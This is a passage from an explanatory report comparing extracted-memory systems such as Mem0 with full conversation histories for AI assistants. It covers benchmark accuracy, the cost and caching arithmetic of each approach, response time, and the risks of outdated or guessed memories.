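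Missing time stamps lowered the accuracy of ChatGPT's memory on LoCoMo's questions about time, where it scored 21.7% against 55.5% for Mem0. When Wu and colleagues tested their best memory design, 40 to 50% of the wrong answers were reading errors, in which the software had retrieved everything needed but the model reading it still failed.

Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of extraction by storing the same histories either as raw exchanges or as extracted facts. Storing facts lowered overall accuracy but improved it on questions that require information from several conversations. Short statements in a uniform style are probably easier to retrieve and compare than excerpts from different chats.

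### Several pieces of evidence

ConvoMem, the Salesforce benchmark, has 75,336 questions, which is enough to measure small differences. Pakhomov and colleagues generated the evidence and the surrounding conversations with the same software, so the evidence can't be identified by its style. They spread the evidence for each question over one to six messages and used several models to check that the question could be answered from all of those messages but not from fewer. Under 5% of the generated examples passed every check.

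They compared full histories, read mainly by Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Mem0. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the ranges cover histories of different lengths.

| Questions | History | Full history | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated facts | Shortest | 94.7 | 77.5 |
| Stated facts, one piece of evidence | 300 conversations | 84 | 61 |
| Stated facts, three pieces | 300 conversations | 75 | 38 |
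| Stated facts, six pieces | 300 conversations | 83 | 25 |
| Preferences | All lengths | 77 to 90 | 30 to 45 |
| Unstated implications | All lengths | 63 to 82 | 25 to 45 |

Mem0's accuracy falls steeply with each extra piece of evidence a question requires, because every piece has to be extracted and then rank high enough to reach the reader. In the question about how many shares the user owns, for example, one missed trade makes the total wrong. Preferences and unstated implications are hard for a different reason. The user's request seldom resembles the remark that matters.

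Accuracy with the full history also fell with length, from an average of 82% over all question types to about 65% as the history grew to 300 conversations. It fell least on questions about changed facts, from 96–98% to 85–92%, which Pakhomov and colleagues attribute to their simulated users announcing changes explicitly. LongMemEval's users mention changes in passing, so its update questions are probably harder.

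A small model loses most of this advantage. With six pieces of evidence and 300 conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.4%, Flash 83.4% and Flash Lite, the cheapest of the three, 52.2%. Flash Lite with the full history still scored twice as high as Mem0.

Pakhomov and colleagues tested the 2025 version of Mem0, before its redesign. The benchmark allows histories of up to three million tokens, but Gemini 2.5 accepts about one million, so the full-history runs must have used histories within that limit.

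### When less text gives better answers

Other testers have compared Mem0 with full histories on LongMemEval using different reader models. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) includes DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning off, and *MemFit* (2026) includes GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model.

| Reader | Full history | Mem0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82.4 | 49.0 | 33.4 |
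| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no reasoning | 66.6 | 59.4 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.8 | 53.6 | 3.2 |

The three teams set up Mem0 differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, Mem0's scores differ by 10 points and the full-history scores by 26, which suggests that the gap between the two methods depends mostly on how well the reader model handles 100,000 tokens. In the *MemFit* comparison, plain retrieval from the raw text scored 61.0% and the MemFit system 64.6%, both higher than the full history.

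Very weak readers gain much more from shorter prompts. When Wu and colleagues gave LongMemEval histories to Mistral-Nemo, an open model from 2024, it answered at best 28.6% of the questions correctly. With retrieved exchanges it answered 64.0%, close to the 68.8% it reached when given only the evidence. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) reports a similar gain for a Mistral model, from 19.2% with the full history to 57.4% with retrieval by meaning. But GLM-4, also an open model, did worse with that retrieval, scoring 31.0% or less, against 38.0% with the full history.

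*Retrieval Beats Cheap Structured Memory* (2026), a preprint from August, compares seven strategies on LoCoMo and LongMemEval. They are the full history, a shortened history, a running summary, notes that only accumulate, fact slots that hold the latest value of each attribute, keyword search over the raw text, and slots combined with keyword search.

On 160 LoCoMo questions, keyword search scored 39.4% and cost 4.8% as much as using the full history, which scored 30.6%. The 9-point lead could be chance (p = 0.09), and the researchers estimate that confirming it would take 360 to 430 questions. It is safer to conclude that keyword search matched the full history. The full-history score is also far below the 92.9% that GPT-5-mini reached on LoCoMo, probably because the reader model was weaker or the judge was stricter.

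The fact slots scored lowest of the memory methods on both benchmarks when an 8-billion-parameter extractor filled them. The researchers had expected slots to excel at changed facts, but on 72 LongMemEval questions about changes, slots scored 37.5% and keyword search 73.6%. A 70-billion-parameter extractor raised the slots' score by 29.2 points, correcting 23 answers and getting 2 wrong that had been right. If these were the same 72 questions, as the counts suggest, the improved slots scored about 67%, still below keyword search. The weakness was mainly in the extractor, so a team that uses a smaller one to save money may lose more accuracy than it expects.

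Keyword search did worse when the evidence lay in several places. On 254 LongMemEval questions about dates, several sessions or missing information, the full history scored 10.2 points higher than keyword search, and only slots combined with keyword search matched the full history. On LoCoMo's multi-hop questions, keyword search retrieved only about 13% of the messages that held the evidence. The researchers call the LongMemEval histories short, but the standard ones are several times longer than LoCoMo's, so the researchers may have used a reduced version.

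The search method can greatly affect accuracy. Yuan, Su and Yao, in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, combined three ways of storing LoCoMo conversations (raw passages, extracted facts and summaries) with three ways of searching them. Average accuracy ranged from 57.1% to 77.2% depending on the search method. An extracted memory may therefore score poorly because of how it was searched. Good retrieval doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The memory system in *Leto* (2026) retrieved 95.4% of the evidence on LongMemEval but answered 73.2% of the questions correctly.

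### One product, scores from 36 to 94

In their 2025 paper, Chhikara and colleagues, who built Mem0, compared it with supplying the full history. On LoCoMo's 1,540 questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader, the full history scored 72.9%, Mem0's graph version 68.4%, Mem0 itself 66.9%, and the best retrieval from raw passages 61.0%. They presented Mem0 as a good trade-off because it was much faster and only slightly less accurate. Zep took the full history's higher score as a sign that LoCoMo is too easy.

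The column headings in that paper's table of scores by question type appear to be mixed up. Weighting the columns by the number of questions of each type gives Mem0 an average of 62.1%, not the published 66.9%. If three headings change places, the totals for Mem0, its graph version, Zep, LangMem and ChatGPT's memory all match the published ones to two decimal places. The "open domain" column then holds the 841 single-hop questions, "single hop" holds the multi-hop ones, and "multi-hop" holds the 96 open-domain ones. On that reading, Zep answered 76.6% of the single-hop questions correctly and Mem0 72.9%, so Mem0 does not have the lead in simple recall that the paper reports.

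In Mem0's *State of AI Agent Memory 2026* (2026), the redesigned system scores 92.5% on LoCoMo and 94.4% on LongMemEval. Its tables do not include a score for the full history. *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) reports the lowest LoCoMo score for Mem0. The table lists the results as percentages.

| Tester | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| *Where to Look and What to Use* | 36.4 | |
| Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit | 57.7 | 49.0 |
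| *MemFit* | | 53.6 |
| *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* | | 59.4 |
| Chhikara and colleagues, 2025 | 66.9 | |
| Mem0, 2026 | 92.5 | 94.4 |

Differences between the tests help explain the spread. Mem0 reports that its April 2026 redesign gained 29.6 points on questions about time and 23.1 on multi-hop questions. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit used a small extractor with ill-suited instructions, and they gave the reader less than a sixth as much memory text per question as Mem0 did in its own runs.

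The score also depends on the reader, the model that answers the questions. GPT-4o answered at most 92.4% of LongMemEval questions correctly when Wu and colleagues gave it only the evidence, so a score of 94.4% probably requires a better reader than GPT-4o, however good the memory is. A lenient judge could also raise the score. Mem0 itself lists most of these factors, along with revisions of the dataset and questions asked before the system has finished processing the conversations. It advises buyers to ask for the evaluation code and publishes its own.

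*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6% on LongMemEval, with eight different main models scoring within 3.4 points of each other. This suggests that capable readers do about equally well once good retrieval has reduced the text. The paper concludes that the memory determines quality and the model doesn't, which would contradict this account of the reader, but all eight models scored above 92%, which leaves little room for differences.

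Nearly everyone who publishes these scores has an interest in them. Mem0 and Zep sell competing products. Academic teams have a milder incentive of the same kind, and MemFit, Leto and StateMem each outscore the other memory systems in their own developers' LongMemEval tables. A developer knows how to configure its own system and may run a rival's with default settings. Mem0's 2026 comparison still lists OpenAI's memory at its 2025 score of 52.9%, beside a note to confirm the source before publishing, although OpenAI has since rebuilt that memory. A buyer's best protection is a full-history row in the same table, with the same reader model and judge, because it shows how well the model does without any memory product.

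### Histories beyond a million tokens

Cutting a long history to fit the context window can eliminate most of a model's accuracy. In *Where to Look and What to Use*, a full-history reader scored 50.6% on LongMemEval's standard version and 12.2% on the 1.5-million-token version, of which it received only 128,000 tokens. The missing text, more than nine-tenths of the history, usually contained the answer. Memory-R1, a memory system in the same comparison, fell from 45.6% to 29.0%.

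*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAM, a benchmark with 2,000 questions about 100 generated conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens. Each conversation follows one user through a continuous story, so a model can't separate the sessions by subject as easily as in LongMemEval. The researchers compared models given the full history with models given the five most relevant exchanges, found by retrieval. At 10 million tokens, the full-history models saw only the most recent part that fitted in their context window. Scores are out of 100.

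| Model | 100,000 tokens, full | Retrieval | 1 million, full | Retrieval | 10 million, latest part | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.2 | 28.0 | 19.9 | 27.1 | 12.2 | 21.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 23.9 | 30.9 | 19.1 | 30.2 | 10.9 | 21.8 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 24.0 | 32.3 | 25.9 | 30.7 | 10.4 | 24.9 |

Retrieval had a higher average score than the full history at every length. At a million tokens, however, Llama-4-Maverick's whole advantage with retrieval came from abstention questions, which the conversation can't answer. It scored 74.2 on these with retrieval and 22.1 with the full history. Its averages on the other nine kinds of question were nearly the same, at 25.9 and 26.3. GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash still did better with retrieval when the abstention questions were excluded. No method scored above about 5 on questions that require a model to notice that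 the user has contradicted herself.

These are small or old models, and much higher scores are now possible. Mem0 reports 64.1 for its current system on the million-token conversations and 48.6 on the longest ones, about twice the best averages in the original paper. It gives no full-history score for comparison.

Three benchmarks from 2026 test newer models or harder kinds of recall.

- In *MemOps* (2026), seven models read long conversations whole, and six of them answered between 79% and 81% of the questions correctly. Most models did better when they saw only the messages around the evidence, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly better with the long history.
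- In *Locomo-Plus* (2026), recall of single facts held steady as dialogues grew longer, and recall of facts spread over time declined gradually. Recall of unstated constraints, such as a broken ankle that rules out a hike, collapsed.
- In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), the strongest agents solved only slightly more than half of the tasks, and neither long context nor any form of memory or search was best throughout.

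None of these comparisons includes a late-2026 model reading a full history of more than a million tokens. The closest evidence of how a strong model performs at that length comes from general tests such as MRCR.

### Do position effects explain the gaps?

*MemMachine* (2026) gives the lost-in-the-middle problem as the first reason why memory systems beat the full history on LoCoMo. But the full history beat Mem0 on LoCoMo in tests by Chhikara and colleagues and by Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit. Overlooking remarks in the middle can only lower the full-history score, so the full history's lead in those tests would have been larger without this problem.

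Where the full history is less accurate, a position effect could be part of the reason, but none of these comparisons includes accuracy by position. Pakhomov and colleagues varied the length of the history and the number of pieces of evidence, and their results fit poorly with a reader that often overlooks individual remarks. With one piece of evidence in 300 conversations, the reader failed 16% of the time. If it had missed each remark independently at that rate, it would have found all the evidence for only about 35% of the questions with six pieces, yet it answered 83% of those questions correctly. This argument isn't conclusive, because six remarks on one subject may make each other easier to find.

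On LongMemEval, GPT-4o scored 87.0% when given only the evidence conversations and 60.6% when given the full history. That 26-point loss combines the effects of position, length and distractors. In short prompts, position alone lowers current large models' scores by only a few points, so length and distractors probably account for most of the loss. Wu and colleagues labelled where each piece of evidence sits and inserted the evidence conversations at random, so anyone with a model's responses to the 500 questions could check this by sorting them by the position of the evidence.

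## Calculating cost and response time

For a user who comes back once a day, extracted memory usually costs far less than resending the full history if a small model does the extracting. Resending the history is cheaper when a cheap model reads it and the user asks only a few questions. It can stay cheaper for hundreds of questions if an expensive model does the extracting and every question arrives while the provider still has the history in its cache. Extraction can also reduce accuracy, which a builder has to weigh against any saving.

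### Two formulas and a break-even point

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit wrote a short formula for each approach. With the full history, the first question costs the full price, because the provider has to process all the text, and each later question costs the cached price. If *F* is the cost of the first call and *L* the cost of each later one, *N* questions cost

*F* + (*N* − 1) × *L*

With extracted memory, the software pays once to extract and index the history, *W*, and then pays a small read cost for each question, *R*:

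*W* + *N* × *R*

Memory has cost less in total once *N* is greater than

(*W* − *F* + *L*) / (*L* − *R*)

The numerator is the extra initial cost of using memory, and the denominator is how much memory saves on each question. If *L* is no larger than *R*, using memory never becomes cheaper overall.

Their March 2026 figures are for histories averaging 101,600 tokens, with GPT-5-nano as the extractor and GPT-5-mini as the reader.

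| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Writing the memory, once (*W*) | $0.0435 |
| Each question answered from memory (*R*) | $0.0013 |
| First question with the full history (*F*) | $0.0265 |
| Each later question with the full history (*L*) | $0.0036 |

The fraction is 9.1 with unrounded figures, so memory is cheaper from the tenth question. After ten questions, memory has cost $0.0568 and the full history $0.0588. After twenty, the totals are $0.0700 and $0.0947, so memory costs 26% less.

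"Question" here means any message that carries the history, including "thanks" or a request unrelated to it. A talkative user can send ten such messages in one sitting.

The cost of later questions is calculated from OpenAI's prices, because LongMemEval has one question per history and the experiment never deliberately sent the same history twice. The measured cost of a full-history request was $0.0293, slightly above the $0.0265 in the formula.

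### What the break-even point depends on

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit repeated the calculation for other lengths. Memory became cheaper at the 13th question for a history of 30,000 tokens, the 10th for 100,000, and the 9th for both 200,000 and 500,000. The break-even point barely moves beyond 100,000 tokens because a longer history raises the cost of extraction, the first call and the later calls in the same proportion. Only the cost of the retrieved text is fixed, and it matters less as the history grows.

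Their costs at different history lengths show a fixed cost of about $0.0011 per call, which presumably pays for the question and the reply. So only about $0.0003 of the $0.0013 read cost pays for the memory strings. The reply costs about the same under both approaches and therefore cancels out of the break-even formula.

For short histories, memory may never save money. GPT-5-mini's cached price is a tenth of its ordinary price. The 1,046 tokens of retrieved strings change with each question, so they are charged at the ordinary price and cost as much as 10,460 cached tokens of history. If the whole history is shorter than that, reading it from the cache is cheaper. Retrieving more text raises the threshold. At the almost 7,000 tokens per question of Mem0's 2026 tests, memory could save money only if the history exceeded about 70,000 tokens, and the break-even point for a 100,000-token history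 would rise from 10 questions to about 28.

For each history, the extractor read about 245,200 tokens, 2.4 times the length of the history, because its input also included instructions and existing memories. It wrote about 83,200 tokens, of which only 3,700 ended up as memory strings. The rest was probably reasoning and decisions about updates. A builder who wants to reduce the write cost should start with those output tokens, because each costs several times as much as an input token.

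The formulas leave out the cost of running the database. They also assume that the history never changes and that its cached copy never expires, both of which are unrealistic for a personal assistant.

### A history that grows

A real user adds to the history every day. If each day adds *s* tokens and she asks one question a day, the reader takes in *s* tokens on the first day, 2*s* on the second, and so on. After *n* days it has read

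*s* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

tokens, so doubling the number of days roughly quadruples the reading. The hour-a-day user adds about 3,570 tokens a day and reaches 100,000 after four weeks. By then, her 28 daily questions have made the reader take in about 1.45 million tokens, more than fourteen times the length of the history. After forty weeks, when the history fills a million-token window, the total is about 140 million.

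With extracted memory, the extractor's work grows only in proportion to the length of the history. The reader model processes about 1,000 tokens per question no matter how long the user has been a customer, unless the builder raises the number of strings it receives.

### How long a cache lasts

Caching lowers the price of this rereading, but only for a short time. The table gives the rules from Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, with prices as multiples of the ordinary input price.

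| Option | Lifetime | Writing to the cache | Reading from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, default | 5 minutes, renewed by each use | 1.25 | 0.1 for most models, 0.05 for Opus 5.5, 0.025 for Fable 5.2 |
| Anthropic, longer | 1 hour | 2 | The same |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later, default | At least 30 minutes | 1.25 | 0.1 for most models, 0.05 for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later, longer | At least 12 hours | 2.5 | The same |

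None of these options guarantees that a cache entry will last until the next day. OpenAI may keep an entry beyond the minimum, and some of its older models can keep one for up to 24 hours, but GPT-5-mini's entries typically last five to ten minutes without use and an hour at most. The March result therefore applies to ten questions asked in one sitting. If the cache has expired before each question, every call costs $0.0265 and memory is cheaper from the second question.

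The live-cache assumption suits software agents much better than people. In *Omokage* (2026), AI agents wrote and tuned code for graphics processors in 840 sessions. Cache reads made up 98.2% of the input tokens because each agent resent its growing context with every request. A person who asks one question before work and another the next morning gets no cache reads.

The cache can expire even during a conversation. Anthropic counts the five minutes from the start of the request, so if a reply takes four minutes to write, the user has about one minute left to respond. Suppose she has a history of 100,000 tokens and sends 20 messages to Fable 5.2 in one sitting. With the five-minute cache and no long pauses, rereading the history costs $1.38, including the write fee. One pause of more than five minutes raises that to $2.36, because the software has to write the cache again. The one-hour cache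 costs $1.98, so it is the better choice if she is likely to pause even once.

Longer cache lifetimes save money only if the history is reused enough. With OpenAI's 12-hour option at the usual read rate, writing the history to the cache and reading it once costs 2.6 times the ordinary input price, while sending it twice without caching costs 2 times that price. The option becomes cheaper than not caching from the second reuse.

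A developer could also keep the cache alive by sending requests that load the prompt without producing a reply, which Anthropic accepts, because each use renews the cache. If this also works for the one-hour cache, one request an hour would cost about $0.50 a day for 100,000 tokens on Fable 5.2, compared with $0.80 for sending the history again each morning. The saving is small and would depend on a price that changes often.

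With Anthropic's newer message threads, the server keeps the conversation for about five minutes after the last response, and the developer sends only the new question (Batitskaia, 2026, *A model remembers nothing*). This doesn't change the calculation much, because the model still reads the whole conversation each time.

### Prices in December 2026

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens. At these prices, a 100,000-token history costs $0.80 to read without a cache and $0.02 from a live cache. The 1,046 tokens of retrieved strings cost about $0.008.

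The break-even point depends mostly on the choice of extractor. GPT-6 Luna, a small model, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens on OpenAI's price list, and Anthropic charges the same for Claude Haiku 5.5 on short prompts. If either used as many tokens as GPT-5-nano did, extracting the whole history would cost about $0.07. Extraction and the first answer together would cost less than $0.08, compared with $0.80 for a single cold reading of the history by Fable 5.2, so memory would be cheaper from the first question.

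A team may still want a stronger extractor, since small ones miss more. If Fable 5.2 extracted the memory with the same token counts, the memory would cost about $5.29 to write and would break even after about 390 questions on a live cache or 7 on a cold one. The next table repeats this calculation for three other models, each acting as both extractor and reader. The GLM-5.3 prices are the September rates of the hosting service Tinker, as listed in *LongHarness Bench* (2026).

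| Model | Cached price, % of input price | History read cold | History read from cache | Extraction | Break-even, live cache | Break-even, cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.5 | $0.80 | $0.02 | $5.29 | 388 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | $0.40 | $0.02 | $2.64 | 144 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $6.61 | 64 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 20 | $0.49 | $0.10 | $2.20 | 20 | 5 |

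These figures exclude the cost of the reply, which is about the same either way. They also exclude cache-write fees, which would raise the cost of a cold reading on Fable 5.2 from $0.80 to $1.00.

The break-even point on a live cache depends heavily on the discount for cached tokens. GPT-6 Astra costs more per token than Fable 5.2, but memory pays off about six times sooner with Astra because its cached tokens are relatively expensive. Discounts also change quickly, so a comparison can be out of date within months. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, charged a tenth of its input price for cached tokens, which gives a break-even point of 64. Fable 5.2 came out five months later with a much deeper discount, which raised the break-even point to 388.

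Most users' actual cost falls between the live and cold columns. Someone who sends 20 messages a day in one sitting pays for one cold reading and 19 cached ones, or $1.18 a day on Fable 5.2. Answering the same messages from memory strings costs about $0.17, so the savings cover even the $5.29 extraction cost on the sixth day.

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's token counts come from an OpenAI tokenizer and would be higher for Claude. Synthorai, which resells access to models, found in *Claude Fable 5* (2026) that this model split a sample of English into about 45% more tokens than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic estimates the increase at about a third. The dollar amounts for Claude are therefore probably too low, but the break-even points hardly change because both approaches cost more.

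### The running example in dollars

The table shows the total cost, as the history grows, for the hour-a-day user, who asks one question a day and gets answers from Fable 5.2. It assumes that extraction tokens grow in proportion to the history. The small extractor is GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Days | History at the end, in tokens | Full history, cold | Full history, if the cache never expired | Memory, small extractor | Memory, Fable 5.2 as extractor |
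|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 100,000 | $11.60 | $1.07 | $0.30 | $5.52 |
| 84 | 300,000 | $102 | $4.89 | $0.90 | $16.57 |
| 280 | 1,000,000 | $1,124 | $35.90 | $3.00 | $55.24 |

The cold column is the realistic one for the full history, because no provider promises to keep a cache until the next day. At those costs, memory with Fable 5.2 as the extractor becomes cheaper than the full history on the 13th day. If the cache never expired, the full history would stay cheaper than memory extracted by Fable 5.2 for all forty weeks, but it would never be cheaper than memory from a small extractor.

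Over four weeks, the difference between the cheapest and the realistic full-history option is about $11 per user, which matters to a company with a million users. The difference is much smaller with a cheap reader. At Haiku 5.5's short-prompt price, the 28 questions would cost about 15 cents with the full history and 7 cents with memory. If the small model can handle the text, a team might reasonably pay the extra 8 cents to avoid building a memory system.

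Extraction can also run in the background, where speed doesn't matter. OpenAI charges half price for work that it can schedule in batches. But then something the user says in the morning may not be in memory by the afternoon.

### Surcharges for long prompts

Some per-token prices rise with the length of the prompt. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI charges twice the ordinary rate for input and cached text, and 1.5 times the ordinary rate for output, when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. The higher rates apply to the whole request, including the first 272,000 tokens.

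The hour-a-day user would cross that line on day 77, when the cost of sending her history cold to GPT-6 Astra rises to $5.50, from $2.71 the day before. The yoga question from earlier, with 450,000 tokens of conversation since August, costs $9.00 cold on GPT-6 Astra and $3.60 on Fable 5.2, for which Anthropic lists a single rate. Answering from memory strings costs about a cent on either model.

Haiku 5.5's price rises much sooner and more steeply. Above 100,000 tokens, every token costs five times as much, and text read from the cache counts towards that limit. One more day of conversation can therefore raise the cost of a cold question from $0.01 to $0.05. A team that reads full histories with a cheap model should check at what length the price rises before estimating its costs, and should count tokens with that model's own tokenizer.

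A builder can avoid most of these steps by capping the history just below the threshold. This requires dropping older text, which adds its own cost because of how caching works.

### Why an early change spoils the cache

A provider's cache stores the intermediate numbers the model computed for each token, called key-value states. Each token's numbers depend on the tokens before it, so if one word near the start of the prompt changes, the model has to recompute the numbers for everything after it. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore reuse a cached prompt only up to the first difference.

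This rule determines where memory strings should go. Suppose a prompt contains 3,000 tokens of fixed instructions, 1,046 tokens of memory strings and 40,000 tokens of the current conversation. The strings change with every question. If they come directly after the instructions, only the instructions match the cache, and Fable 5.2 reads the other 41,000 tokens at full price, which costs $0.33 per message. If the strings come at the end, next to the new question, the instructions and the conversation both match, and each message costs about $0.017, roughly a twentieth as much.

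Putting the strings at the end creates a smaller problem on the next turn. If the software leaves the old strings in the conversation, each turn adds another thousand tokens. If it removes them, the prompt changes at that point and the model must reprocess the last exchange, which is usually short. OpenAI's models from GPT-6.2 onwards append the request's top-level instructions after the conversation, which makes them a convenient place for the strings. Those tokens cost full price each time but leave the cached part intact. Several recent Claude models let developers add a system instruction partway through the conversation for the same purpose.

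With the full-history approach, the software should only add new conversations at the end. Today's date should go at the end too, because a new date at the top would invalidate the entire cache each morning. Once the history reaches the limit, deleting the oldest conversation changes the start of the history, so the cache no longer matches anything after the instructions. Deleting a month of old text at once, instead of one conversation every day, limits this to once a month.

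A profile that a model keeps rewriting has the same problem if it sits at the top of the prompt. Updating it only between conversations avoids this, because the cache would usually have expired by then.

Less obvious changes also prevent cache reuse. In Anthropic's API, turning web search on or off, changing a tool's description or adding an image can invalidate part of the cache. Some programming languages write the fields of a data structure in random order, so two requests that look identical to the developer may not match. Both providers report how many tokens each call read from the cache, and a sudden fall in that number is the quickest way to spot a mistake.

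### Response time

Pakhomov and colleagues timed both approaches on questions about facts that users had stated. With a short history, the full-history approach answered in 1 to 2 seconds, while Mem0 took 3 to 4 because it had to search first. At 300 conversations, the full history took 23 seconds and Mem0 took 3 to 7. The two were equally fast at about 10 to 20 conversations, so a daily user would notice the difference within a few weeks.

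Most of the full-history times are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast model from 2025. The times for Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded 80 seconds. Newer models and hardware have probably reduced these times, but the model still has more to read as the history grows. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit cite an even larger difference reported by Mem0's developers, who said their system reduced the 95th-percentile response time on LoCoMo by 91%. Only the slowest 5% of replies take longer than the 95th-percentile time.

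Pakhomov and colleagues also report that using the full history costs up to 95 times as much per question as Mem0 at 300 conversations, $0.09 compared with about $0.001. This ratio is less certain than the response times, because elsewhere in the paper they put Flash's cost at $0.0185 per answer at the same length, which would make the ratio about 20. They don't explain the difference.

Reading in parallel can shorten the wait without any stored memory. Pakhomov and colleagues split 300 conversations into 30 blocks of ten, had a model pick out the relevant information from each block, and then used another call to write the answer. They estimate that running all 30 blocks at once could cut the reading time by a factor of up to 30, from over 80 seconds to under 3. This is a best case, since the answer has to wait for the slowest block. Thirty requests also add overhead that can outweigh the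 savings for short histories.

Caching also reduces the time before a reply starts. According to OpenAI's guide, however, the cache's minimum lifetime guarantees only the lower price, and a request may still take as long as an uncached one. Both companies let a developer load the prompt into the cache in advance, for instance when the user opens the app, but the developer pays for a cache write that is wasted if the user closes the app without sending a message.

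### The cost of writing a reply after a long history

A long history also makes the model write its reply more slowly. To produce each new token, the model uses the stored numbers for every earlier token, so the work per token grows with the length of the context. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) measured this at Nvidia in *You don't need long context*, using models anyone can download and run.

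The researchers ran three models on groups of eight or sixteen H100 processors, a common data-centre chip. They set a maximum prompt length, drew each request's length at random within it, and had the model write 1,024 tokens after each prompt. They then raised the number of simultaneous requests to find the highest total speed, and converted that speed to a dollar cost at a rental price of $3.85 per processor per hour. The prompts were already in the cache, so the results include only the cost of writing. The table compares prompt limits of 256,000 and 16,000 tokens.

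| Model | Cost of writing a token with a 256,000-token limit, relative to 16,000 |
|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 3.6 times |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5.6 times |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 7 times |

Because the lengths were spread evenly up to the limit, the average prompt in the long condition was about half the maximum. A service that sent histories of 256,000 tokens every time would presumably do worse.

Long contexts reduce what providers save by sharing hardware between users. According to *SnowballCost* (2026), a processor has to read two kinds of data for each step of writing. The model's parameters are the same for everyone, so a group of 64 requests can share one reading of them. The stored context is different for each request, so the processor has to read it separately for all 64. As contexts grow, this second part takes up more of the time. In one test with short replies of about 2,000 tokens, the total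 speed for 64 simultaneous requests was 42 times that of a single request, and the gain shrank as the text grew.

Belcak and colleagues also ran smaller models on an Nvidia DGX Spark, a desktop computer for AI work, serving one request at a time. Several of the models took about twice as long to write each token at the longest contexts as at the shortest, and used more memory. A personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer for privacy would therefore slow down noticeably as the history grew.

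A developer using an API mostly doesn't pay this cost directly, because providers usually charge the same for an output token regardless of prompt length. GPT-6 Astra's output price rises to 1.5 times the usual rate after a long prompt, which passes on some of the cost. A team that hosts its own model pays all of it, so the cost of the reply no longer cancels out of the break-even formula. The same reply is several times more expensive to generate after a long history than after a thousand tokens of memory strings, which lowers the break-even point for memory even when the cache is always live.

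## Keeping memories correct, relevant and under the user's control

Recall benchmarks measure whether an assistant can produce a fact when asked for it, but not how stored facts affect its other replies. A fact may be out of date or may have only been the extractor's guess, and even a correct fact can distort an answer to which it is irrelevant. An operator who uses memory strings can check the store for these faults, but with a full history they show up only in the replies.

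### Memories that go out of date

A stored memory can become false without the user saying anything. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for a dinner recommendation in Singapore, flies home to California, and later asks for take-out that is still open. Using the outdated memory, ChatGPT lists restaurants in Singapore. The comparison step that replaces old memories can't correct this, because it runs only when the user says something new, and users rarely mention that a trip has ended.

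Other memories go stale because the system kept both the old and new versions. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* reports that OpenAI admitted in June 2026 that ChatGPT's saved memories could contradict one another and that users had to manage updates by hand. OpenAI now rewrites memories in the background, as described earlier, while Anthropic has Claude save changes during the chat. Rewriting removes the fixed wording that some people relied on. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user who had treated the old list as a "lightweight configuration layer" found the change disruptive.

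A full history also contains the Singapore remark, but with its date and everything the user said afterwards, so a capable model can work out that the trip has ended. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on questions that depended on a preference the user had since changed, giving them the same dialogues either in full or through one of seven memory systems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the outdated preference 16% of the time with the full dialogue, 22% with passages retrieved from the raw text, 41% with Mem0 and 49% with LightMem. Qwen3-8B, a small model, did so 56% of the time with the full dialogue and between 51% and 70% with the memory systems.

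Qwen3-8B often answered incorrectly even when the memory system retrieved the user's new preference. A-MEM gave it both the old and the new preference in 99% of cases, and the model answered 24% of those correctly. With Mem0, it answered 53% correctly when it saw only the new preference and 26% when it saw both. A small model therefore benefits if the software removes outdated preferences before they reach the prompt.

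An operator can scan a memory store for strings that may be outdated, such as those more than a month old that contain words like "next week" or "planning", and for contradictory pairs that give different values for the same thing. Neither check works on a full history, where the best sign of errors is how often users correct the assistant about their own lives. That count is also worth keeping for memory strings.

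### Guesses stored as facts

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, gives the example of an entry recording that a user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". A reader can't tell from the entry alone whether the user said exactly that or said only that a job offer made her nervous.

Extractors can also drop the context that shows a statement was hypothetical. In *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, Grush (2026) describes running a mock investment exercise with an assistant and making clear that it was for fun. Almost six months later, while he was planning real investments, the assistant told him how much his imaginary stock had gained.

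Users seldom ask an assistant to save the memories it keeps. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 memory updates in ChatGPT logs and found that users had requested only 4.6% of them. ChatGPT had extracted the rest automatically from conversation. A user who never opens the settings page may not know that these memories exist.

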